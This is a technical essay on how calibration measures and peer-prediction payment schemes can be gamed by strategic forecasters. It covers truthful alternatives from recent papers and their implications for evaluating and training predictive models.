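Unlike a proper score, the expected calibration error (ECE) is computed over a whole set of forecasts. Developers often report it to show that users can take a model's confidence at face value. But a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities can often lower her ECE by misreporting them.

### Why pooling forecasts lowers ECE

Suppose a forecaster knows that two independent events have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If she reports 0.4 and 0.6, each report falls in its own bin, and the ECE is the average gap between report and outcome. If she reports 0.5 for both, the reports share a bin, and the ECE is the gap between 0.5 and the fraction of the two events that happened.

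| Outcome | Probability | ECE of reporting 0.4 and 0.6 | ECE of reporting 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither happens | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A happens | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only B happens | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Honest reporting doubles her expected ECE and never lowers her ECE, whatever the outcome. The Brier score ranks the two strategies correctly, with an expected loss of 0.24 for the honest reports and 0.25 for the others. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that, for any forecasts and outcomes, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the ECE. They prove the same for the main alternatives to ECE that researchers had proposed.

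More data helps only a little. With 500 questions of each kind, the honest forecaster can expect an ECE of about 0.017 and the one who always says 0.5 about 0.012. If every question has its own probability, more data doesn't help at all. Hartline and colleagues consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster then almost never repeats a report, so each report is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and her ECE is at least 1/3 however many questions there are. If she always says 0.5 instead, her ECE approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

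Grouping nearby forecasts into wider bins, as most developers do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that an honest forecaster with n forecasts spread over m bins has an ECE of order √(m/n) from chance alone, while a constant forecast, which uses only one bin, has an ECE of order 1/√n.

### Calibration without knowledge

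A forecaster who always gives the same forecast has to know the event's long-run frequency to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing that frequency. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this result in which an opponent chooses each of T outcomes after seeing all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster can keep her expected ECE below a constant times T^(−1/3), so making a thousand times as many forecasts cuts the bound to a tenth.

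The forecaster has to choose her forecasts partly at random. An opponent who could predict the next forecast would make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5.

In a simple method of this kind, the forecaster uses the levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a tally for each. The tally is the number of events that happened when she forecast that level, minus the sum of those forecasts. A positive tally means that those forecasts were too low on average. The tally at level 0 can't be negative and the tally at level 1 can't be positive. So either some level has a tally of zero, and she reports that level, or there are two neighboring levels where the lower has a positive tally and the upper has a negative one.

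In the second case she picks one of the two levels at random, favoring the one whose tally is closer to zero. If level 0.6 has a tally of +3 and level 0.7 has a tally of −1, she reports 0.6 with probability 1/4 and 0.7 with probability 3/4. If the event happens, reporting 0.6 worsens its tally, while reporting 0.7 improves its tally. If the event doesn't happen, the effects reverse. Weighted by the size of the tallies, the expected effects nearly cancel either way, so the opponent can't do much damage. Finer levels make the cancellation more exact.

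Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose the outcomes look like coin flips but follow a pattern that an expert knows. The expert and the bookkeeper both have a low calibration error, but the expert's Brier score is 0 and the bookkeeper's is about 0.25.

### How much a dishonest forecaster can gain

Haghtalab and colleagues set three conditions for a calibration measure. Completeness means that correct forecasts get an average error that shrinks toward zero as forecasts accumulate. Soundness means that systematically wrong forecasts get an error that doesn't shrink. Truthfulness means that a forecaster who knows the true chances does best, or nearly best, by reporting them. Proper scores meet the last two conditions but not completeness, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many flips there are.

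The test of truthfulness uses a sequence of three-event blocks. The first event in each block is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster predicts 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic forecaster also predicts 0.5 for the coin flip. If the coin-flip event happened, she then predicts 0.5 for the event that can't happen, and otherwise she predicts 0.5 for the event that must. Exactly one of her two forecasts of 0.5 comes true in every block, so her ECE is zero. Over 300 forecasts, the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013, entirely because of chance in the coin flips. The strategic forecaster's Brier score is twice as bad, at 0.167 against 0.083.

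Haghtalab and colleagues found such gaps in every calibration measure they examined. The table gives total error over T forecasts, so dividing by T gives the average error.

| Measure | Strategic forecaster, in the worst case found | Honest forecaster, same case |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | 0 | at least proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration error, Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | at least proportional to √T |
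| U-Calibration | at most a constant | at least proportional to √T |

The measures in the second row avoid the sharp bins of ECE. The smooth calibration error, for example, is the largest value of Σ f(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ), where pₜ is a forecast, xₜ is its outcome and f can be any function whose values and slope stay between −1 and 1. A tiny change in the forecasts changes this error only slightly, but a forecaster can still lower it by balancing. For any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like √T, while some strategy keeps it to a power of log T.

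They make it unreliable to offset earlier errors with later forecasts. To compute their subsampled smooth calibration error, they flip a fair coin for each forecast to decide whether to include it, compute the smooth calibration error of the included forecasts, and average over all possible outcomes of the flips. A strategic forecaster can't be sure that an earlier error and the forecast meant to offset it will both be included. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy could achieve. The constant is the same for every sequence, but they don't give its value, so a strategic forecaster may still get a lower expected error than an honest one.

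The guarantee also fails if the forecasts affect the outcomes. In the paper's example, the first event is a fair coin flip. If the forecaster gives it probability 0, no later event happens. Otherwise, all later events are fair coin flips too. Honest forecasts have a calibration error that grows like √T over T events, while always forecasting 0 keeps the error bounded. Performative forecasts cause the same problem for proper scores.

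*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if the outcomes are independent. A better design therefore cannot remove the remaining gap.

The argument is simplest for measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of n fair coin flips will land heads, then predicts n events that are certain to happen. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, every flip lands tails. If she is honest throughout, her record then has n forecasts of 0.5 that all failed and n correct forecasts of 1. If she instead keeps forecasting 0.5, half of the 2n events happen, and her record looks perfectly calibrated. For large n, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error, so a forecaster who is honest except in this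 case has a lower average error than one who is always honest. A longer argument covers measures that depend on order.

This argument guarantees only an exponentially small gain, and Gokul and colleagues also show that a measure can be very nearly truthful. They take the average smooth calibration error, subtract a threshold that allows for bad luck, count any negative result as zero, and add the Brier score multiplied by a small weight. As forecasts accumulate, the threshold and the weight shrink toward zero, and the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 very quickly. With 10,000 forecasts, one permitted setting makes the threshold and the weight both 0.1, so when the smooth calibration error is below 0.1, only the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest.

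### The worst case over all proper scores

Different people use the same forecast for different decisions, and each decision corresponds to a proper score. U-Calibration is meant to protect all of these users at once. For each bounded proper score, it measures how far the forecasts fall short of the best constant forecast in hindsight, and it takes the largest shortfall. If the result is small, no user would have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and relying on the base rate. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that U-Calibration is far from truthful, even though every score it uses rewards honesty.

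Honest reporting is the best strategy under a proper score that the designer fixes in advance. Here the outcomes determine which score counts, and a dishonest report can minimize the expected value of the largest of several losses. Suppose one user loses 0.2 if he acts and the event doesn't happen, and 0.8 if he fails to act and it does. He should act when the probability is above 0.2. A second user has these losses reversed and should act above 0.8. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.77 would report it honestly if her penalty were either user's loss alone. Suppose instead that her penalty is the larger of the two losses. If she reports 0.77, only the first user acts, and her penalty is 0.2 whether or not the event happens. If she reports 0.81, both act, and her penalty is 0.8 with probability 0.23 and otherwise zero. Her expected penalty is then only 0.184, so she exaggerates.

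The gap can be very large over many events, because users' decisions change abruptly at their thresholds. Suppose each event's chance is within a millionth of one half. After each event that happens, the next chance is slightly higher, and after each one that doesn't, it is slightly lower, with each step half as large as the one before. Then every event that happened had a lower chance than every event that didn't. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, a user whose threshold lies between the two groups acts on exactly the events that don't happen, so he is wrong every time and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If she instead reports 0.5 throughout, the shortfall grows only like √T. Qiao and Zhao prove gaps of this size for U-Calibration. They also show that no measure can avoid them if it protects all users and gives honest forecasts of fair coins a total error of order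 √T.

Adding a little random noise to each true probability removes such finely arranged sequences. But Qiao and Zhao find that forecasters can still lower their U-Calibration error by exaggerating their uncertainty. They propose the step calibration error instead. For each cutoff, add up outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below it; the error is the largest absolute total. With random subsampling, this measure protects all users, and if the events are independent, the error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the best strategy's. In the noisy setting, the factor grows slowly as the noise shrinks.

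### Perfectly truthful measures

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster must give all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each cutoff q between 0 and 1, the designer splits the T forecasts into those below q and those at or above it, adds up forecast minus outcome in each group, and squares each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all values of q.

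If the true chances are pₜ and the outcomes are independent, a group of forecasts rₜ has an expected squared total of

(Σ (rₜ − pₜ))² + Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

The first term is zero for honest forecasts. The second is the variance of the outcomes, and its sum over the groups is the same however the forecasts are grouped. A forecaster can change the groups by misreporting, but this doesn't lower her expected error. The usual binned errors divide by the size of each bin or take absolute values, so chance counts for less in large bins, and a forecaster can lower her expected error by pooling her forecasts into fewer bins. The same proof covers any rule for grouping forecasts that doesn't depend on the outcomes, though some of these rules make weak tests of calibration. With a single group, for example, the measure detects only whether the forecasts are right on average.

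In the example with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, honest reports and two reports of 0.5 both have an expected error of 0.12. Honesty is strictly better only when the expectation is also taken over which questions come up. If each of the two questions is equally likely to have a chance of 0.4 or 0.6, the honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.12, and the one who always says 0.5 has an expected error of 0.125.

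These figures are the Brier scores, 0.24 and 0.25, divided by the number of questions. The same holds for any calibrated forecaster, so the reward for being informative shrinks as the number of questions grows, while the penalty for bias doesn't. With 1,000 such questions, always saying 0.5 instead of reporting honestly raises the error by 0.00001, and saying 0.51 instead of 0.5 raises it by another 0.0001. The same two changes raise the Brier score by 0.01 and 0.0001. So under calibration error, a forecaster who can't be both fully informative and unbiased has reason to give up a lot of information to remove a small bias.

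Both assumptions matter. If outcomes arrive one at a time, the strategic forecaster in the three-event blocks has zero error under this measure, and the honest one doesn't. If outcomes are related, honest forecasts can have a higher expected error than dishonest ones even when all forecasts are made before any outcome arrives. For example, two wordings of one question about an election must have the same answer. If yes and no are equally likely, reporting 0.5 for both gives an expected error of 0.25, but reporting 0.4 and 0.6 gives about 0.23, because some cutoffs fall between the two reports, and at those cutoffs their errors aren't added together before squaring. A set of benchmark questions may contain many such pairs.

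Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with several possible answers. One of their measures treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the results. Many developers check only a model's confidence in its top answer. Extending the method directly to this case brings back the incentive to answer wrongly that Pęski and Stewart studied. If three answers have chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, naming the first with a confidence of 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, but naming the third with a confidence of 0.34 gives only about 0.15. Lu and colleagues remove this incentive by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions, to the measure. This added term shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows, but it is always large enough that naming the most likely answer is the best choice.

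They also tested the measures on nine image classifiers, saved at many points during training and recalibrated with a single parameter. Under the usual confidence-based error, the more accurate classifiers looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Under the truthful measures, they had lower error for every number of bins. For nearly calibrated classifiers, however, the truthful measures are close to proper losses divided by the number of questions, so most of this stability comes from rewarding good predictions, which a proper loss does without any bins. Lu and colleagues warn that the ranking may fail for badly calibrated predictors, a group likely to include language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

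### Does minimizing a proper loss produce calibration?

Training on a proper loss does not guarantee a calibrated model. The forecaster in the proofs can report any probability, but a real model can represent only some patterns of predictions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model with the lowest proper loss in a limited family can be badly calibrated, even when the family contains a perfectly calibrated model.

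Their example uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of probabilities to a number x. Half of the cases have the answer no, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have the answer yes, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of yes is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can't match this shape. We calculate that the curve with the lowest logarithmic loss gives a probability of about 0.76 at x = 0.8, where the true probability is 0.5. Logistic regression can also produce a flat curve at 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss because it ignores x.

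Błasiok and colleagues identify the missing condition, which is that no relabeling of a model's outputs, such as changing every 0.76 to 0.5, lowers its expected loss. For any strictly proper loss, a model meets this condition exactly when it is perfectly calibrated. Changing 0.76 to 0.5 lowers the loss if those cases turn out yes half the time, but no relabeling can lower it when each output already matches how often its cases turn out yes.

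The paper also proves an approximate version, because real models are at best nearly calibrated. Call a relabeling gradual if the size of its correction changes no faster than the model's output, and let the gap be the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gradual relabeling can achieve. The gap is at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error. For example, if the best gradual relabeling reduces the loss by 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

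Families that can relabel their own outputs meet the condition if training works well. A decision tree can change the numbers at its leaves, and a neural network can add a few layers, which logistic regression can't do. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this may explain why many large networks are well calibrated after training on a proper loss, but for ordinary training methods they offer it as a heuristic, not a theorem. The loss also has to be low on new data. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration that Guo and colleagues found in earlier image classifiers to training that fitted small datasets exactly, which left room for improvement on other images. The theorem is only about calibration, so a model that always reports the base rate passes the test as well as one that gets every answer right.

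### Targets and diagnostics

For questions that resolve, a proper score is the safest target. It rewards honesty and information, works on one question at a time, and doesn't require independent outcomes. The truthful measures of Hartline and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues can also serve as targets if the questions are independent and the model commits to all its forecasts before seeing any outcome. A developer might choose one if small biases matter more to her than lost information. When outcomes arrive one at a time, the subsampled error and the measure of Gokul and colleagues limit how much a forecaster can gain by being dishonest.

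ECE, the smooth calibration error, the distance from calibration and U-Calibration are suitable only as diagnostics for models trained on another objective. Developers should report them beside a proper score, which distinguishes a well-informed model from a constant forecast. A recalibration test is also useful, because how much a simple relabeling of the predictions reduces held-out loss is provably related to calibration error.

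A developer who trains ten models on a proper loss and releases the one with the lowest ECE has turned a diagnostic into a target without training on it. When two of the models are equally honest, she will tend to choose the one that pools its forecasts, which is less informative.

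## Proofs for scoring one question against other people's reports

Proper scores and calibration measures compare reports with outcomes. If nobody will learn the outcome, a designer can still compare one person's report with another's. The simplest method is to pay people for agreeing, but this gives them a reason to hide unusual experiences. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example with two equally common kinds of product. Customers like the better kind 85% of the time and the worse kind 45% of the time. A customer who disliked hers now suspects it is the worse kind, but she still thinks the next customer has a 54% chance of liking it. If the designer pays her only for matching the next customer's report, she will say she liked it.

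### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues instead treat a customer's report as a forecast of another customer's report, a method they call peer prediction. The designer has to know how common each kind of product is and how often customers like each kind. The customer reports only whether she liked the product, and the designer uses Bayes' rule to calculate from her report the probability that another customer will say he liked it. Once he has reported, the designer scores that probability with a strictly proper scoring rule and pays her accordingly.

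In the example, a report of "disliked" produces a forecast of 54% that the next customer liked the product, and a report of "liked" produces one of 71%. A customer who disliked the product believes 54%, so under a proper score she does best by reporting honestly, even though she expects the next customer to disagree with her. With the logarithmic score, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

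Suppose two reviewers judge a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer's private impression is right 80% of the time. A reviewer with a good impression gives the paper an 80% chance of being good, so the chance that her colleague also has a good impression is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. After a bad impression, it is 0.32. Suppose her impression is good and her colleague is honest. If she says "good", her expected Brier loss is 0.68 · 0.32 = 0.218. If she says "bad", the designer scores the prediction 0.32 instead of 0.68, which adds 0.36² = 0.130 and brings her expected loss to 0.347.

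The proof works whenever different private impressions lead to different beliefs about the other person's report. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and prove that it fails only by coincidence. But the beliefs may differ very little. If impressions are right only 55% of the time, the two forecasts are 0.505 and 0.495, and lying lowers the expected score by 0.0001. The designer would have to pay about 1,300 times as much to make the expected loss from lying as large as before.

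Reviewers also need a reason to read the paper. A reviewer who says "good" without reading it has an expected loss of 0.282, which is 0.065 more than an honest reader's. If reading costs her $100 in time, the designer has to pay more than $1,540 per unit of Brier score. The designer can also add a fixed sum to everyone's pay so that nobody loses money, without changing which report is best.

### When everyone gives the same answer

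These calculations assume that the colleague is honest. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), no method without access to the truth can make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, because each person's reward always depends on the others' reports. The table gives the expected Brier loss of a reviewer with a good impression.

| What her colleague does | She says "good" | She says "bad" |
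|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.218 | 0.347 |
| Always says "good" | 0.102 | 0.462 |
| Always says "bad" | 0.462 | 0.102 |
| Says the opposite of what he thinks | 0.347 | 0.218 |

If both reviewers always say "good", neither gains by changing her answer. The designer still scores them on a forecast of 0.68, and since the other report is always "good", each reviewer's loss is 0.32² = 0.102, less than half an honest reviewer's. This equilibrium is uninformative, since the reviewers can reach it without reading the paper and the designer learns nothing from their reports. If both reviewers reverse their answers, they score the same as honest reviewers, and a designer who doesn't notice will draw the wrong conclusion.

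Miller and colleagues suggest making the payments add up to zero, so that the reviewers can't all gain by colluding. With at least three reviewers, the designer can do this by subtracting from each reviewer's pay the score of another reviewer whose score the first can't affect. In the example, honest reviewers and reviewers who always say "good" then both earn zero on average. The uninformative equilibrium no longer pays more, but it still saves reviewers the trouble of reading. The designer can also choose whom to compare with whom at random after the reports are in, and hire an outside expert when the reports look suspicious. The expert has to be able to judge the paper without the reviewers' help.

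Many later researchers compare answers across several questions. For a single question, the designer needs other ways to make the uninformative equilibrium less attractive.

### Reviewers who know more than the designer assumes

The proof also assumes that an honest reviewer would make the same forecast as the designer. Suppose a reviewer knows the author's earlier work and, before reading the paper, thinks it has a 90% chance of being good. After a bad impression, she still thinks it is 69% likely to be good, so she gives her colleague a 62% chance of saying "good". If she says "good", the designer will score her on a forecast that her colleague is 68% likely to say "good". If she says "bad", that forecast will be 32%. Since 68% is much closer to her belief, she says "good". In this example, any reviewer who starts above 80% has a reason to hide a bad impression.

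Miller and colleagues propose asking reviewers for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the paper, and using those beliefs in the calculation. This works if reviewers can put their prior knowledge into numbers.

A reviewer may also have an idea of how her colleagues will see a proposal, separate from her own opinion of it. If the designer asks only for her opinion, an economist on a panel with computer scientists may shade it toward what she expects them to say. Miller and colleagues compare her to the yes-men in Canice Prendergast's 1993 model, in which employees report partly what they think the boss will think. To avoid this, the designer can ask each reviewer for a separate judgment from the point of view of each discipline. Reviewers are then honest as long as nothing else they know helps predict the other reports.

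### Surprisingly common answers

A method that Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* doesn't require the designer to know the prior. Each respondent answers two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? If she gives answer k, her score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share she predicted, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for j, and α is a positive weight. The term with α is a logarithmic score for her predictions, and she maximizes that score by predicting honestly. The other term, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted.

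People have reason to expect their true answer to be more common than the group predicts. A customer who disliked a product takes her own dislike as evidence that others will dislike it too. Customers who liked it don't have this evidence, so they predict fewer dislikes. The collective prediction combines both groups' predictions, so she expects it to underestimate how many people disliked the product.

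In the example of Miller and colleagues, a customer who disliked the product expects an information score of about 0.15 if she says "disliked" and −0.19 if she says "liked", assuming a very large number of honest respondents. She therefore answers honestly, even though she thinks any other customer is more likely to have liked the product. If she were paid for agreeing with another customer, she would say "liked".

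The method is closely related to proper scores. Suppose an observer wants to know which kind of product it is and has heard one other customer's answer. With a very large number of honest respondents, a respondent's expected information score equals the amount by which her answer would improve the observer's expected logarithmic score. She expects a lower score from an answer that doesn't reflect her experience, because it would mislead the observer.

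The number of respondents has to be large because their answers take the place of the missing outcome. Lehmann gives the example of a reviewer who predicts that one in 16 colleagues will recommend a paper. With fewer than 16 colleagues, even a good prediction of one in 16 can't match the actual share. In a small group, a respondent's own answer also changes the share that determines her score.

For honesty to be best, she must believe that the others are honest, that they share her prior and that people with the same experience draw the same conclusions from it. The last condition can easily fail. Someone who knows that her shellfish allergy is rare doesn't take it as a sign that others have it, so she has no reason to expect a surprising number of allergies. Respondents' priors may also differ, and Lehmann notes that they often do in publicly available data.

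The uninformative equilibrium remains, but the designer can make honesty score higher. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. If everyone is honest, the average score is (1 − α) · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ), which is positive if α is below 1 and people's experiences differ. But people would score just as high by consistently swapping the answers, and Lehmann cites later work showing that some dishonest equilibria score at least as high as honesty.

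### A version for small groups

In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes adapted the truth serum to questions with two answers and groups of three or more. Their robust version still asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol review the paper from the earlier example. To score Ann's answer, the designer starts with Ben's prediction y of the share of "good" answers. The designer raises it if Ann said "good" and lowers it if she said "bad", in both cases by the smaller of y and 1 − y. The designer then uses the Brier score to grade the result as a forecast of Carol's answer. The designer also grades Ann's prediction against Carol's answer.

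If Ben has a good impression, he predicts 0.68. Ann's answer raises this to 1 if she says "good" and lowers it to 0.36 if she says "bad". If Ann also has a good impression, Carol is 76% likely to say "good", which is closer to 1 than to 0.36. If Ann has a bad impression, the two impressions cancel and the chance is 50%, which is closer to 0.36. In both cases, honesty gives her the better forecast. If Ben has a bad impression, he predicts 0.32, Ann's answer turns it into 0.64 or 0, and honesty is again better. Ann therefore does best by answering honestly, even if she doesn't know what Ben predicted.

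Ann must believe that Ben and Carol are honest, that they all share a prior, and that a good impression makes other good impressions more likely. The size of the group no longer matters, but the uninformative equilibrium is very attractive. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the forecasts are exactly right and nobody loses anything, whereas honest reviewers lose 0.218 on their predictions alone. Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings later extended the robust version to questions with more than two answers.

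### The source, the target and the expert

Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu proposed another method for three people in 2020. As Lehmann describes it, one person, the expert, forecasts the answer of another, the target. The expert then sees the answer of the third person, the source, and revises her forecast. The designer pays the expert for accurate forecasts and pays the source for the accuracy of the revised one. Subtracting the score of the expert's original forecast from the source's pay doesn't change the source's incentives, because she can't affect that forecast. Her pay then equals the amount by which her answer improves the expert's score.

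In the paper's example, an expert with a good impression first gives the target a 68% chance of saying "good". She raises this to 76% if the source says "good" and lowers it to 50% if the source says "bad". A source with a good impression doesn't know whether the expert's impression is good or bad. Averaged over both possibilities, the source improves the expert's logarithmic score by 0.034 by being honest and worsens it by 0.119 by lying.

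The target earns nothing for accuracy or honesty. But the two people who answer don't know which of them is the source, so each has reason to answer as if they were the source. The source must believe that the target is honest and that the expert will interpret the source's answer correctly. Because the expert does the updating, the designer doesn't need to know the prior, but the expert has to understand how the other two people's answers are related.

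If everyone always says "good", the expert's original forecast is already perfect, so the source can't improve it and scores 0, compared with 0.034 for honesty. With the logarithmic score, the average improvement is the mutual information between the two answers given what the expert already knew, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. By the data processing inequality, people can't increase this quantity by altering their answers without new information. So no dishonest equilibrium gives the source a higher average score than the honest one, although she scores the same if everyone reverses their answers.

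Two weaknesses remain. An honest source gains only 0.034 by forming an opinion, so the designer has to pay about 30 times her cost of forming one. Identical answers are also easy for the expert to forecast, so if her pay depends only on accuracy, she would like the others to agree on a single answer.

### Forecasts graded by a later forecast

The methods above collect separate reports but don't combine them into a single forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let people report in sequence. Each sees all earlier forecasts of some yes-or-no question and adds her own. Nobody ever learns the answer, and the final forecast takes its place. If the final probability is r, someone who changes the forecast from p to q earns

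r · ln(q / p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is the expected logarithmic score of her forecast minus that of the previous forecast, with both expectations computed as if the event had probability r. (Srinivasan and colleagues call the underlying score the negative cross-entropy.) If she raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market ends at 0.9, she earns about 0.25.

She does best by reporting the final forecast she expects, which may differ from her own belief. If the last person doesn't see her report, she has a reason to shift her report toward the common prior. Suppose the event is equally likely to happen or not, and she and the last person each have a private signal that is right 80% of the time. After a signal for yes, she believes 0.8. The last person's forecast will be 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 otherwise, so she expects 0.608 and reports that.

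If the last person does see her report, she may be able to mislead him. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's signal lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.49, but a different signal would have raised it to 0.99. The last person has almost no information of his own and will accept whatever she reports. If she reports 0.49, her expected score is −0.693. If she reports 0.99, his forecast will also be about 0.99 and her score will be −0.055, because the score is higher when both forecasts are nearly certain than when both are near 0.5.

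Both problems disappear if the last person is much better informed than she is. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between her belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

¼ · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) · (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here k is the number of additional signals the last person has, η is the lowest probability any signal can have, and δ measures how informative the weakest signal is. If every signal is right 80% of the time, η and δ are both 0.2, and 21 later reports are enough to make the gap at most one percentage point. If signals are right 55% of the time, the bound requires 461 reports.

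Honesty can be strictly best even when this gap isn't zero, because each person has only a few possible signals and can misreport only by acting as if they had a different one. For signals that are right 80% of the time, the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues gives six later reports. But one step of the proof holds only while forecasts stay between η and 1 − η, here 0.2 and 0.8. A long series of reports can easily leave this range, so the guarantee is weaker for markets that are nearly certain.

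The market also has to end. Miller and colleagues had noticed that if people report in a known order, the last person has no reason to be careful, because there is no later report to score hers against. The person before her then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggested having the last few people report simultaneously, so that the designer can compare their reports with one another.

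Srinivasan and colleagues end the market with a fixed probability after each report, so nobody knows whether their report is the last. The last k people get a flat fee because too few reports follow theirs. If k is 6 and the designer wants to score about 50 people, the market stops with probability 1/56 after each report. Each person then has about a 10% chance of the flat fee and a 90% chance of a score that rewards honesty.

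For honesty to be a respondent's best strategy, she must believe that everyone else reports honestly, updates rationally and shares her prior, and that enough informed people will report after her. She must also believe that everyone's signals are independent given the true answer. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where, for example, everyone has read the same mistaken article, which leaves the last person to report more confident than she is but not better informed.

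If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody after the first person improves on the previous one, so they earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore consider the uninformative equilibrium unappealing. But the payments add up to the improvement of the last scored forecast over the starting one, so a group can gain by pretending to be certain. If honest people have moved from 0.5 to 0.7 by the end, they earn about 0.08 in total. A group that agrees to say 0.99 earns about 0.64, all of which goes to the first person unless they share it. If the designer instead grades each person against someone a fixed, even number of steps later, people can alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited amounts.

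### Telling people that honesty pays

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and doesn't yet recommend any of them for science, policy or business. One reason is that the evidence from experiments with people is weak. Another is that people can't respond to the incentive if they don't understand how their reports affect their pay. The second reason applies less to language models, since training on a score can change a model's reports without anyone explaining the score to it.

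Researchers often tell respondents that they will earn the most by being honest, without explaining the truth serum. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. The promise is true only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold, and a designer can't know either in advance. Respondents who discover this may stop trusting instructions.

Lehmann also thinks that self-resolving markets are peer prediction in sequence and asks why a designer wouldn't use a conventional market. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed one in 2020 that closes at a random time and pays out at the closing price, and argued that people would trade honestly because they prefer telling the truth. Lehmann objects that nothing outside such a market determines what its asset is worth, so it is a bubble. Srinivasan and colleagues have a partial answer, since their proof ties the final forecast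 to people's private information, but only in the honest equilibrium.

Lehmann recommends using a proper score when the designer can sometimes learn the truth. The designer can check answers at random and pay only for those, scaling up the payments as Chen, Kash and coauthors do for rarely taken actions. For example, a journal could ask reviewers how likely each of twenty studies is to replicate and then repeat one chosen at random. A risk-neutral reviewer then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reviewers say. The journal doesn't need to know her prior or assume that she shares it with anyone.

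## Proofs for scoring across many questions

The mechanisms for a single question all require the designer to know the prior, respondents to predict other people's answers, or a long line of people to report in turn. When the same people answer many similar questions, the designer can often use their answers to the other questions instead.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

Large online courses often have students grade one another's work, and a student can save time by passing everyone. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a payment rule for such yes-or-no judgments. In its simplest version, a grader earns 1 if her answer matches another grader's answer to the same question. She also loses 1 if her answer to a second question matches his answer to a third.

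Suppose the two reviewers from the previous section, whose impressions are right 80% of the time, review many papers that are each equally likely to be good or bad. If both are honest, they agree about the same paper 68% of the time and about two different papers 50% of the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per paper on average. If both always say "good", they agree every time in both cases and earn 0. This uninformative equilibrium paid more than honesty under simple peer prediction, but here it pays less. Reviewers who toss coins also earn 0 on average, whatever the coins' bias.

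If one reviewer swaps the labels while the other is honest, they agree about the same paper only 32% of the time and earn −0.18. If both swap, they earn 0.18, the same as when both are honest.

In general, if a share g of the papers is good and the reviewers are right with probabilities p and r, honest reporting earns an average of 2g(1 − g)(2p − 1)(2r − 1) per paper. A reviewer earns more by being more accurate, so she has a reason to read. If reading costs her $100 a paper, the designer has to pay more than $556 per unit of reward. But if 95% of the papers are good, as when reviewers look for a rare flaw, the average reward falls to 0.034 and the designer has to pay more than about $2,900 per unit.

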